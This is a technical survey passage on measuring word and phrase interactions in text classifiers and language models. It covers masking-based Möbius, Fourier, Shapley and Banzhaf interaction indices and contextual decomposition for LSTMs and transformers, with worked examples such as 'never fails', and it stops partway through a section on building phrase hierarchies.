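# Recovering token and phrase interactions in text classifiers and large language models

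## What an interaction between words is and how masking measures it

A text classifier gives a passage a score for each of several labels, such as "positive review" or "negative review". A large language model takes a prompt and returns probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it produces an answer by repeating that step. In both, the effect of a word often depends on the words around it. An interaction is the joint effect of a group of words on the output, which is what remains of the group's effect after subtracting the effects of its single words and any smaller groups within it. To recover interactions, researchers take a trained model and one text, and work out which groups of words have joint effects and how large those effects are.

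The best-known explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, give each word a single number and do not look for groups. SHAP uses a scoring rule from cooperative game theory, while LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to illustrate the problem. A sentiment classifier rates it positive, and hiding "never" turns the rating negative. Yet methods that score words singly give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". From those scores, a reader could reasonably conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise, and would then wrongly expect it to rate "Her acting fails to impress" as positive. The credit belongs to the two words together, which a list with one number per word cannot show.

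### Features, masks and the value function

A feature is one unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or hide. It can be a token, a word, a phrase or a whole sentence, and this choice determines how fine-grained the explanation is. If each word is a feature, "Her acting never fails to impress" has six features.

A mask is a choice of which features to keep. The experimenter either replaces each of the other features with a placeholder or deletes it. In their text experiments, Kang and colleagues used as the placeholder the symbol that a model's vocabulary reserves for unknown words. Running the model once on one masked input is a model call, and model calls account for most of the computation in nearly everything that follows.

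Let N be the set of all n features and S the set of features that a mask keeps. The value function f(S) is the number the model returns when only the features in S remain, so f(N) is the output on the intact text and f(∅) is the output when everything is masked. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of word-score and related methods, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, because it determines what the absence of a feature means. For example, *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) reports different word scores for the same prediction depending on whether the method replaces a masked word with zeros or averages over likely substitutes.

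S can mean different things in different papers, which matters when comparing their formulas. Kang and colleagues first define S as the set of masked words, but a few lines later they use a binary vector in which a zero marks a masked word, which amounts to the opposite. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines S as the set of kept words, and every formula below uses that definition.

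### Turning an output into one number

The value function has to return a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw score before the model converts its scores into probabilities.

A generative model has no such single output, since under each mask it might write a different answer. The common solution is to store the answer that the model gave to the intact prompt and to measure how probable that same answer is under each mask. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses a target of this form. If the stored answer consists of the tokens y_1 to y_L, and x_S is the prompt with only the features in S kept, then

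f(S) = Σ_t log p(y_t given x_S and y_1 … y_{t−1}).

The model assigns a probability to each token of the stored answer, given the masked prompt and the stored tokens before it, without generating new text. The log-probabilities can be summed over the whole answer or over a span of interest. Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity, which is this sum divided by the length of the answer. Since the answer is fixed, the division only rescales every effect equally. For a true-or-false question, they took the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which addresses the slightly different question of why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

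Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until someone states the five terms of a "contract": the score under study, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the features that may receive credit. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the correct attribution for "noir" depends on the question. If the question is what made "noir" likely as the next token, an attribution method will give much of the credit to "Le chien est", which the model has just produced. If the question is which word of the prompt accounts for "noir", the method should credit "black".

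Nguyen tested OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 short factual questions. When the model's own earlier output could receive credit, it received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen calls the mistake of reading such a result as a sign of how little the prompt mattered the "self-attribution fallacy". The choice of score also had a large effect on how the prompt words were ranked. The rankings for a token's logit and its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.62 between the rankings for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between those for the log-probability and the probability.

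All of these numbers come from Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's gradients from a blank input to the real one, so they do not carry over directly to masking. If an experimenter hides one word at a time, a token's probability and log-probability always agree on which removal lowers them most, since one always rises with the other. They can disagree once a method adds and subtracts outputs from several masks, as every measure of interaction does.

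Whether two words interact can depend on the scale, as an invented example shows. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.2 with either one kept, and 0.4 with both kept. On the probability scale the words seem to reinforce each other, because each adds 0.1 separately but together they add 0.3. On the log scale there is no interaction, because each word doubles the probability whether or not the other is present. "No interaction" therefore means that the effects add up on the chosen scale. Logits and log-probabilities are probably the better default for text, because independent pieces of evidence that multiply the odds or the probability do not register as joint effects. Even with that default, a paper that reports interactions without naming the target quantity has left out part of the result.

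### The joint effect of a group

The basic measurement is a difference of differences. Take two words i and j and a context C, meaning a set of other words that the mask also keeps. Adding i to the context changes the output by some amount, and adding i when j is already there changes it by another. The gap between these amounts is the discrete derivative, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write as

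Δ_{i,j} f(C) = f(C ∪ {i,j}) − f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C ∪ {j}) + f(C).

A positive value means that each word raises the other's contribution, and a negative value means that each lowers it. Two phrases that state the same fact often have a negative interaction because the second adds little once the first is there, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the phrases conflict.

For a larger group T the same idea repeats:

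Δ_T f(C) = Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|L|) f(C ∪ L).

The sum runs over every subset L of the group, with alternating signs. The order of the interaction is the number of features in the group. For each context, a pair needs four model outputs, a triple needs eight and a group of five needs 32.

That leaves the question of which context to use. The Möbius coefficient takes the barest one, with every word outside the group hidden:

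m(T) = Δ_T f(∅) = Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|L|) f(L).

For any mask, the coefficients of all the groups it keeps whole add up exactly to the model's output, f(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T). Each coefficient thus works as the weight of an AND condition, counting only when every word in its group is present.

### "Never fails" worked through

The following numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short. Treat "never" and "fails" as the only two features and suppose the classifier's positive logit, measured from a neutral point, is

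- f(neither) = 0
- f(never) = −1
- f(fails) = −2
- f(both) = +2

"Never" and "fails" each sound negative alone, but together they sound positive. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general formula for the Möbius coefficients of two features. With these values, the coefficients are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", and 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = +5 for the pair. They add up to 2, the model's output on the full phrase. The coefficients accurately describe the model's behavior, in which each word has a mildly negative effect and having both adds a strong positive one.

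A word's Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. If "never" comes first, it changes the output by −1, and "fails" then changes it by +3. If "fails" comes first, it changes the output by −2, and "never" then changes it by +4. The Shapley values are therefore +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails".

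So both words get positive credit although each is negative alone, which is the pattern in Kang and colleagues' sentence. This is the correct result of the Shapley rule, which divides the pair's +5 equally between the two words. Each gets 2.5, which is enough to outweigh its negative effect. The two scores still sum to the correct total of 2, but they aren't enough to work out what happens when one of the words is missing.

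### Averaging over contexts

With only two features, we can measure the pair in only one context, the empty one, but real texts have many contexts. If we add "impress" to the example as a third feature, the outputs with "impress" kept might be +1 for "impress" alone, −2 with "never", −3 with "fails" and +3 with both (these values are also invented). The discrete derivative of "never" and "fails" in this context is 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 9, compared with 5 without "impress". The Möbius coefficient of the pair stays at 5, and the extra 4 is the Möbius coefficient of the triple.

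The joint effect of "never fails" is 5 or 9 depending on the context, and neither value is the single right one. An interaction index averages the effect over contexts. Two averaging rules are standard, and both have the form Σ_C w(C) Δ_T f(C), where C runs over all sets of words outside the group T.

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, w(C) = 1 / 2^(n−|T|).

The Shapley interaction index uses w(C) = |C|! (n−|T|−|C|)! / (n−|T|+1)!. It gives each context size the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the contexts of that size.

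In the three-word example, the Banzhaf and Shapley indices both equal (5 + 9) / 2 = 7. They can differ in longer texts. A pair in a four-word text has four contexts: one with neither of the other words, two with one of them, and one with both. Banzhaf weights each context at 1/4. Shapley weights the contexts with neither or both of the other words at 1/3 each, and the two with one word at 1/6 each. The difference in weighting is much larger in a text of a hundred words. Nearly all contexts then keep about half of the words, so the Banzhaf index depends almost entirely on how the model behaves on half-masked text, while the Shapley index gives equal total weight to each context size, including nearly empty and nearly complete contexts.

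For a single word, these formulas reduce to that word's Banzhaf and Shapley values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats them all as one family whose members differ only in their weights. The Möbius coefficient also belongs to this family, with all its weight on the empty context.

Möbius coefficients sum to the model's output, but Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices together do not. The Shapley values of single words already sum to f(N) − f(∅), and Tsai and colleagues stress that the interaction indices for pairs and larger groups come on top of that total. In the two-word example, the word scores are 1.5 and 0.5 and the pair's index is 5, which makes 7, while the output is 2. The 5 measures how strongly the words depend on each other, not a share of the prediction. Tsai and colleagues list other indices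 that do restore the sum, but these require further assumptions about how to divide the credit.

### Fourier coefficients and their conversions

The Möbius coefficients break the value function into AND conditions. The Fourier coefficients break it into parity conditions:

F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^|S∩T| f(S).

Computing F(T) directly requires running the model on every possible mask. Each output gets a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the words in T and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number, and F(T) is the average of these signed outputs. For the pair in the two-word example, this gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. The inverse uses the same signs, f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), so the Fourier coefficients also reproduce every output exactly.

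A parity condition, whose sign flips with each word present, is harder to picture than an AND condition. One reason to use it is that its coefficients are less sensitive to errors in the model's outputs. A Möbius coefficient of order five adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if each output is off by 0.1, the coefficient can be off by 3.2. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the same errors can shift it by at most 0.1. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form for this reason, and they point out that one can still compute the AND terms from the finished surrogate, the simpler function that a method fits to the model's outputs.

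The other reason is a close tie to the Banzhaf index. Sort the masks in the sum for F(T) by what they keep outside T. For each such context, the signed outputs add up to the discrete derivative Δ_T f(C), apart from an overall sign of (−1)^|T|. The Fourier coefficient is therefore the discrete derivative summed over all contexts and divided by 2^n, where a true average would divide by the number of contexts, 2^(n−|T|). Correcting for the sign and the divisor gives

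Banzhaf interaction index of T = (−2)^|T| F(T).

For "never fails" this is 4 × 1.25 = 5, as it should be. Butler and colleagues print −2F(T) for this index in a table of conversions. That holds for single words only. Applied to the pair it would give −2.5, which has half the correct size and the wrong sign, and would turn a reinforcing pair into a redundant one. Kang and colleagues derive the correct formula, together with two others:

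- Möbius coefficient: m(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ_{S⊇T} F(S)
- Shapley interaction index of T: (−2)^|T| Σ F(S) / (|S| − |T| + 1), where the sum runs over the sets S that contain T and exceed it by an even number of words

For a single word, the second formula gives the Shapley value, which is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S| over all odd-sized sets S that contain the word. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices of the pair agreed in the three-word example because the only larger set there has one word more than the pair, and the condition on set sizes excludes it from the sum.

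The two-word example, complete:

| Words kept, or group | Output f | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient | Shapley and Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | – |
| never | −1 | −1 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| both | +2 | +5 | +1.25 | +5 |

The Fourier coefficients of the single words are negative even though their Banzhaf values are positive. Because S stands for the kept words, keeping a word flips the sign of its term, so a word that raises the output on average has a negative coefficient. If S stood for the masked words instead, every odd-order coefficient would change sign and every even-order coefficient would stay the same. A mix-up between the conventions is easy to miss because the coefficients of pairs are the same under both.

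### Too many subsets, and what makes the problem tractable

Each feature is either kept or masked, so n features have 2^n possible masks and as many coefficients. Six words have 64 masks, and a laptop can run them all. Thirty words have about a billion, which would take twelve days at a thousand model calls per second, and forty words would take 35 years at the same rate. Running every mask is infeasible for a film review of a few hundred words.

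Looking only at small groups of words can still leave too many to handle. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but about 75 million groups of five. A single output also never isolates one group, because every mask involves many groups at once.

Recovery is possible when the coefficients are sparse, meaning that only a few of the 2^n are large. The large coefficients also usually belong to small groups of words. Both are empirical claims about trained models and need not hold for every input. Kang and colleagues search for the few large coefficients in inputs of hundreds of words, and they say their method can fail when the coefficients are not sparse.

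Sparsity also depends on the kind of coefficient. A pure AND of five words has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the words. A pure parity of five words has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 32 nonzero Möbius coefficients, the largest of them 32 times the size of the Fourier coefficient. Anyone who reports that a model "has few interactions" should therefore name the transform.

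To check whether a short list of coefficients is good enough, researchers build a surrogate f̂ from the list and compare it with the model. The standard measure is faithfulness, or R²:

R² = 1 − Σ_S (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ_S (f(S) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average output over all masks. A value of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. Values below zero are possible and do occur. Since nobody can sum over all masks of a long text, Kang and colleagues estimate R² on 10,000 random test masks for each input, and Butler and colleagues on 1,000.

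In the two-word example, the best surrogate that uses only separate word effects misses all four outputs by 1.25 and reaches an R² of 0.29. A surrogate that adds up the Shapley values does worse, with an R² of −0.43. It is exact when neither word or both words are kept, but it predicts +1.5 for "never" alone and +0.5 for "fails" alone, where the model gives −1 and −2. Shapley values are defined to sum to the output on the intact text, not to predict outputs on masked text, and Kang and colleagues give this explanation for SHAP's poor R² on real reviews. Adding the one pair term to the best word-only surrogate brings R² to 1.

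The variance of the outputs over all masks equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, leaving out F(∅). So the most faithful surrogate with a given number of terms keeps the coefficients that are largest in absolute value, and its R² is the fraction of the variance they account for. In the example, the variance is 2.19, of which the pair contributes 1.56.

R² counts all masks equally, and most masks of a long text keep about half the words; for 100 words, nearly all keep between 35 and 65. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model well on text with about half its words missing. It is much weaker evidence that the surrogate is accurate on the intact sentence, or the sentence with one word removed, which is what most people asking for an explanation have in mind. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the original text, and SHAP's fitting procedure gives more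 weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the words. A method can therefore score lower on R² and still describe the model's behaviour near the original sentence reasonably well.

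## Contextual decomposition: splitting the forward pass into a phrase and the rest

Contextual decomposition needs only a single run of the network on the intact text, whereas masking requires several altered copies. It splits every intermediate number into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that comes from everything else. The phrase's part at the output is the phrase score, which measures the contribution of the phrase as a whole. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced the method for LSTMs, then a standard building block of language software, and tested it on sentiment classifiers.

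### How an LSTM combines words

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries two vectors from each word to the next. The cell state c_t acts as a memory, and the hidden state h_t is what the network reads out of that memory after word t. Three "gates", vectors with values between 0 and 1, control the traffic. The forget gate scales the old memory, the input gate scales the new material, and the output gate scales what passes into the hidden state. With ⊙ for multiplication element by element, the update is

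c_t = forget_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + input_t ⊙ new_t

h_t = output_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The network computes each gate from the current word's vector x_t and the previous hidden state. For the input gate,

input_t = σ(W x_t + V h_{t−1} + b),

where W and V are learned weights, b is a learned constant (the bias), and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other two gates have the same form with their own weights. The new material does too, except that tanh, which has a range from −1 to 1, replaces σ. After the last word, the classifier multiplies the hidden state by a final set of weights to get a logit for each class.

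Words interact mainly through the products in the first equation. "Never" changes the hidden state, and that change affects both what the network writes to memory when it reads "fails" and how strongly it writes it.

### Splitting one update

Murdoch and colleagues write both states as sums, h_t = β_t + γ_t and c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t. The β terms are meant to hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ terms everything that involves other words. All four start at zero, and each new word updates them.

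The first obstacle is that a gate applies a curved function to a sum, and the sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids. The method therefore needs a rule that divides the function's output among the terms that went in, which Murdoch and colleagues call a linearization. Their rule is the Shapley rule from the previous section, applied to the terms inside one neuron in place of the words of a text: a term's share is the change it causes, averaged over all orders of adding the terms. For two terms inside a tanh, the share of the first is

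L(y_1) = ½ [tanh(y_1) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y_1 + y_2) − tanh(y_2)].

Suppose the phrase contributes y_1 = 1 and the rest of the text contributes y_2 = −2. The neuron's output is tanh(−1) = −0.76. If we add the phrase first, it changes the output by 0.76, and if we add it second, by −0.76 + 0.96 = 0.20. Its share is the average, 0.48. The same calculation gives the rest of the text a share of −1.24, and the two shares add up to −0.76. A share can lie outside tanh's range of −1 to 1, as −1.24 does.

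There are never more than four terms, so there are at most 24 orders to average. Murdoch and colleagues always put the bias first, because this gave better results than averaging over every order.

After this step, each gate is the sum of a phrase part, a rest part and a bias part. The phrase part includes the contribution of β_{t−1} and, if the current word is in the phrase, that word's contribution. Otherwise, the word's contribution goes in the rest part. Multiplying the input gate by the new material gives nine products. The table below uses invented values for a single neuron, with a gate of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9 and new material of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1.

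| Input gate | New material: phrase (0.4) | New material: rest (−0.6) | New material: bias (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrase (0.3) | 0.12, to β | −0.18, to γ | 0.03, to β |
| rest (0.1) | 0.04, to γ | −0.06, to γ | 0.01, to γ |
| bias (0.5) | 0.20, to β | −0.30, to γ | 0.05, to γ |

A product goes to β if it combines two phrase parts, or a phrase part and a bias. Any product that involves the rest goes to γ, and so does bias times bias. Here β receives 0.35 and γ receives −0.44, which add up to the neuron's true value of −0.09. According to the method, the phrase pushed the neuron's value up, even though the total is slightly negative.

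The forget gate works the same way. Multiplying its three parts by the two parts of the old memory gives six more products. The two that combine β^c_{t−1} with the gate's phrase or bias part go to β, and the other four go to γ. The new β^c_t is the sum of all the products assigned to β.

The two-term formula splits tanh(c_t) into shares for β^c_t and γ^c_t, and multiplying each share by the output gate gives the two parts of the hidden state. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so did not improve their results. The gate that scales the phrase's share therefore still depends on words outside the phrase, so β does not come strictly from the phrase alone.

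At the end of the text, applying the final weights to β_T gives the phrase score. This score is on the logit scale, where the phrase score and the score of the rest add up exactly to the model's output.

### From phrase scores to interactions

A phrase score is not yet an interaction. To get one, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

interaction = score("never fails") − score("never") − score("fails").

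Each of the three scores comes from a separate decomposition of the same sentence. When "fails" is the phrase, "never" belongs to the rest, and every product of the two goes to γ. When "never fails" is the phrase, those products go to β. The subtraction mostly recovers these products, along with some differences in how the activation functions split their outputs between β and γ.

The formula has the same form as the Möbius coefficient of a pair when the output on the fully masked text is zero. But a phrase score is a share of the output on the intact text, and there may be no masked input for which the model outputs that score. The formula's result and the Möbius coefficient can even have opposite signs.

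For longer phrases, the result depends on where the phrase is split. If a five-word phrase consists of a negation and the four words it negates, the subtraction gives one number for all the interactions between the negation and those words. It does not separate an interaction between two words from one that requires all five.

### The experiments on sentiment

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on two sets of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with human sentiment labels for each whole review and each phrase in its grammatical tree. The LSTM classified 87.2% of these reviews correctly. The Yelp set had 560,000 training reviews, and the LSTM's error rate on Yelp was 4.6%. For computational reasons, they explained only a random subset of Yelp sentences of up to 40 words.

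They compared contextual decomposition with four other methods. One multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output, and the second is Integrated Gradients. The third, "leave one out", replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in log-probability. The fourth, "cell decomposition", is an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam that divides the LSTM's output into word contributions. All the methods except leave one out and contextual decomposition scored a phrase by adding up its word scores.

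Murdoch and colleagues first tested single words by checking how well each method's scores correlated with the coefficients of a logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word one fixed coefficient. A later test used SST reviews containing a phrase that has the opposite sentiment to the whole review and makes up between a third and two thirds of its length. A good method should give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart the two distributions of scores are, from 0 for no separation in the expected direction to 1 for complete separation.

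| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

The word correlations are best treated as a sanity check. Contextual decomposition does only slightly better than Integrated Gradients on SST, and worse than cell decomposition on Yelp. A regression on word counts also includes no interactions between words, so an LSTM that uses context well should differ from it somewhat.

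Contextual decomposition clearly leads on phrase separation, which is closer to the question of interest. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. One review praises an actress's looks and acting, then complains about her choices. Of the five methods, only contextual decomposition scored the praise as positive. However, the comparison uses human labels, so it would penalize a method for correctly reporting that the LSTM misread a phrase.

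A related test used short phrases that contain a strongly dissenting part. In "used to be my favorite", the whole phrase is negative, but "favorite" has a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for similar cases, using phrases of up to five words with an absolute logistic regression score above 1.5. The score distributions for positive and negative dissenting parts were nearly identical under the four other methods but clearly separated under contextual decomposition.

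It is less clear that the other methods got this wrong. Leave one out measures what happens when "favorite" is removed from this particular sentence, and the review may well become less negative. Contextual decomposition is designed to measure what "favorite" contributes by itself. The test favors methods that measure this separate contribution, which is the right quantity for seeing how a negative phrase arises from positive parts but a poor fit for predicting the effect of an edit.

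Only the negation test used interaction scores directly. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that open with a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks". They separated positive negations ("isn't a bad film") from negative ones ("isn't very interesting"). To calculate each interaction, they subtracted the scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole. The two groups' interactions fell near opposite ends of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. Leave one out, the only other method in the comparison that can produce such scores, also captured some of the negations, but its two groups overlapped around zero. The evidence is a plot of the distributions, without a summary statistic.

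The final weights turn the vector β_T into a score, but the vector itself can also represent a phrase or an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the data for every word and every two-word interaction, then looked up nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never fails", "never dull" and "n't drag", while those of "bad" included "dull", "awful" and "dreary". The researchers present this as anecdotal, but it suggests that the LSTM treated "never fails" as a kind of praise in its own right.

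These tests show that the interaction scores agree with human readings of sentiment. That is indirect evidence that the scores describe the model, because none of the tests compares a score with what the model does when someone changes the text.

### Extending the split to transformers

Transformers, the architecture of BERT and of today's large language models, pass information between words through attention instead of LSTM gates. For each position i, an attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores how well the query at i matches the key at each position j, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive weights α_ij that sum to 1 over j. The output at i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j α_ij v_j.

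Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, extended the method to this architecture under the name CD-T. Their first version divides only the value vectors and leaves the attention weights whole:

β_i = Σ_j α_ij β_j^v and γ_i = Σ_j α_ij γ_j^v.

They found this easier to implement and reliable enough. However, the attention weights stay the same whichever phrase is under study, so at this step the share of "never fails" is the share of "never" plus the share of "fails". The interaction score therefore misses any effect "never" has on how strongly the model attends to "fails". Any joint effect has to come from other steps, mainly the activation functions. The revised version, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (ICLR 2025), also carries the split through the queries,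 keys and softmax.

The remaining steps need rules too. An activation function gets the same two-order average as tanh in the LSTM. A linear layer passes β and γ through separately and divides its bias b between them in proportion to their sizes, so that the phrase part becomes

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

Layer normalization is harder to split because it divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on β and γ together. Hsu and colleagues give no separate rule for it. One option is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, which scales β and γ by the same factor. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) did this for short phrases in their own variant of contextual decomposition and reported better results than when they also split the standard deviation.

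Hsu and colleagues also describe a safeguard against numerical instability, which can build up over many layers. When β and γ have opposite signs, the safeguard sets one to zero and gives the other the whole sum. In the tanh example, shares of 0.48 and −1.24 would become 0 and −0.76, or −0.76 and 0. This may do little harm when ranking the parts of a network, but it hides the opposition between a phrase and its context, which the LSTM experiments were designed to detect.

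### Evidence from transformers

Most tests of CD-T have examined parts of the network rather than words. The same procedure can start from an attention head, with β as the head's output on this input minus its average output, and γ as that average. Following β forward shows how much the head influences later heads or the final answer. Hsu and colleagues used this to find circuits, small sets of components that account for most of the model's behaviour on a task.

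The first version used a BERT model that reads cancer grades from pathology reports. The CD-T circuit retained 46% of the full model's performance, compared with 41.9% for a circuit found by path patching, an older technique, but the CD-T circuit was somewhat larger. The revised version used three standard tasks for which other researchers had worked out circuits by hand: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, predicting a year later than a given one, and completing the documentation of a Python function. The first two tasks used GPT-2 small, and the third used a four-layer model built for such research.

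Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with two automated methods, ACDC and EAP. ACDC often took hours and matched the hand-made circuits no better than CD-T did. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks. On the year task, GPT-2 answered correctly 98.1% of the time with only the attention heads of the CD-T circuit active, compared with 99.2% for the full model. On the Python task, among examples that the full model gets right, the CD-T circuit was correct 57% of the time and a circuit found by hand 54%.

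There is less evidence for words and phrases. Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T reliably finds words and phrases of contrasting sentiment or topic in BERT models trained on SST-2, a two-class version of the treebank, and on news articles. They also asked people to rank explanations from four methods by how much each led them to trust the model. CD-T had an average rank of 2.1, where 1 is best, which put it ahead of SHAP and LIME and about level with Integrated Gradients. Since Integrated Gradients produces only word scores, this result has little to do with interactions.

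Jin and colleagues had already applied contextual decomposition to BERT in 2019. On SST-2, its phrase scores correlated with human sentiment ratings at 0.47 for an LSTM but only 0.31 for BERT. For single words, the correlation with the coefficients of a linear model fell from 0.62 for the LSTM to 0.23 for BERT. On a task of identifying relations between people and organisations, the word correlation dropped from 0.65 to practically zero. A gradient-based version of SHAP reached 0.60 on the same BERT phrases from SST-2, so BERT itself was not the obstacle. These results show that the method's success on LSTMs doesn't automatically carry over to BERT, but they predate CD-T and its rules for attention, so they don't settle how well the newer version works.

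Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, continued the work on circuits by using CD-T to find the attention heads behind sentiment classification of Indonesian text in Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters. Hsu and colleagues had computed each head's average output from specially altered prompts, such as sentences with random names. Such prompts are hard to construct for natural text, so Nur'aini and colleagues averaged over 75 ordinary examples, split equally among the classes. The original score measured only the size of a head's influence, so it could select heads that push toward the wrong answer. They also replaced this with a signed score for how far each head's contribution points toward the correct label.

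In the smaller model this selected about 63 of 512 heads. With only those heads active, the model retained 81% of its accuracy on Indonesian, and disabling only those heads reduced accuracy by 53%. With an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, the model retained 43% when only they were active and lost 14% when only they were disabled. Part of the gap reflects the selection procedure, which pruned the circuit to do well on these same two measures. But in the larger model, disabling the circuit reduced accuracy by 54% and disabling random heads reduced it by only 4%, a difference that is hard to explain by pruning alone.

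*Beyond Patching* (2026) lists contextual decomposition among the ways to find circuits without contrasting prompts. That description fits the version by Nur'aini and colleagues better than the original. *DePass* (2025), a closely related method, holds the attention scores and feed-forward activations fixed and divides the forward pass into contributions that add up exactly. If each contribution comes from a single word, a phrase's contribution is the sum of its words' contributions, with no remainder to interpret as an interaction.

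### The choice of rules

The parts would add up to the model's output under any assignment of the products, so the sum does not show that the division is right. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 products in each LSTM update, of which the original rule gives five to the phrase, and they argue that the rule discards relevant information. Their example is a verb that has to agree with a distant subject. The subject alone determines whether the verb is singular or plural, but the words in between determine when the model needs that information. The original rule counts everything that passes through those words' gates as "rest".

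Their generalised version lets the researcher choose which products to credit to the phrase. In the setting they use most, the phrase gets credit for its content even when other words control the gate, and for the bias-times-bias product while the network is reading a word of the phrase. In the invented table above, this setting adds 0.04 and 0.05 to the phrase's share, raising it from 0.35 to 0.44 without any change to the model or the sentence.

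Jumelet and colleagues also object to placing the bias first in every ordering, which makes its share independent of the other terms and, in their view, too large. Switching to the full average changed their numbers but not their conclusions. Jin and colleagues object that a phrase's score still depends on the surrounding words, which matters most when the scores are used to build a hierarchy.

Murdoch and colleagues chose their variants of the rule partly by which gave better results, and the separation of 0.74 on SST is a practical reason to accept their choice. But they measured results by agreement with human judgments of sentiment. Where no such judgments exist, there is little to guide the choice of rule, so a careful user would check that an interaction appears under more than one.

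### Cost and access

Hsu and colleagues estimate that one decomposition takes about as much computation as an ordinary run of the model and less than three times the memory. Scoring a phrase of any length therefore takes about one modified forward pass, whereas masking needs 32 model calls for a group of five words in a single context.

For a single pair of words, the advantage over masking is small, because contextual decomposition needs three decompositions and masking needs four outputs. The advantage grows with the length of the phrase and the number of contexts that masking would have to average over. Scoring every contiguous span still takes a lot of computation, because a 100-word text has 5,050 of them. Murdoch and colleagues describe the method for contiguous phrases, so it would need to be adapted for two words at opposite ends of a review.

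Contextual decomposition takes little computation, but it also requires the model's weights and intermediate values. Masking needs only a score, so it works even with a commercial model whose interface reports log-probabilities. Each new type of layer also needs its own decomposition rule, and there can be more than one way to write it. The two versions of CD-T, written a year apart by the same authors, divide the same layer differently.

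## Building a hierarchy of phrases for one prediction

A 20-word review contains 210 contiguous phrases, far more than a reader would want to inspect. A hierarchy shows a small, nested selection of them, with single words at the bottom, the whole text at the top and the most informative phrases in between, each with its own score. Reading from the bottom up shows where the sentiment changes and which words changed it. Any method for building a hierarchy must define how to score phrases and how to choose which ones to include.

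### Growing phrases from single words

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, were the first to explain individual predictions of neural networks with trees of this kind. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), takes its phrase scores from contextual decomposition, with some changes to the rules for dividing a layer. It then builds the tree from the bottom up:

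1. Score every word and put all the words in a queue, highest score first.
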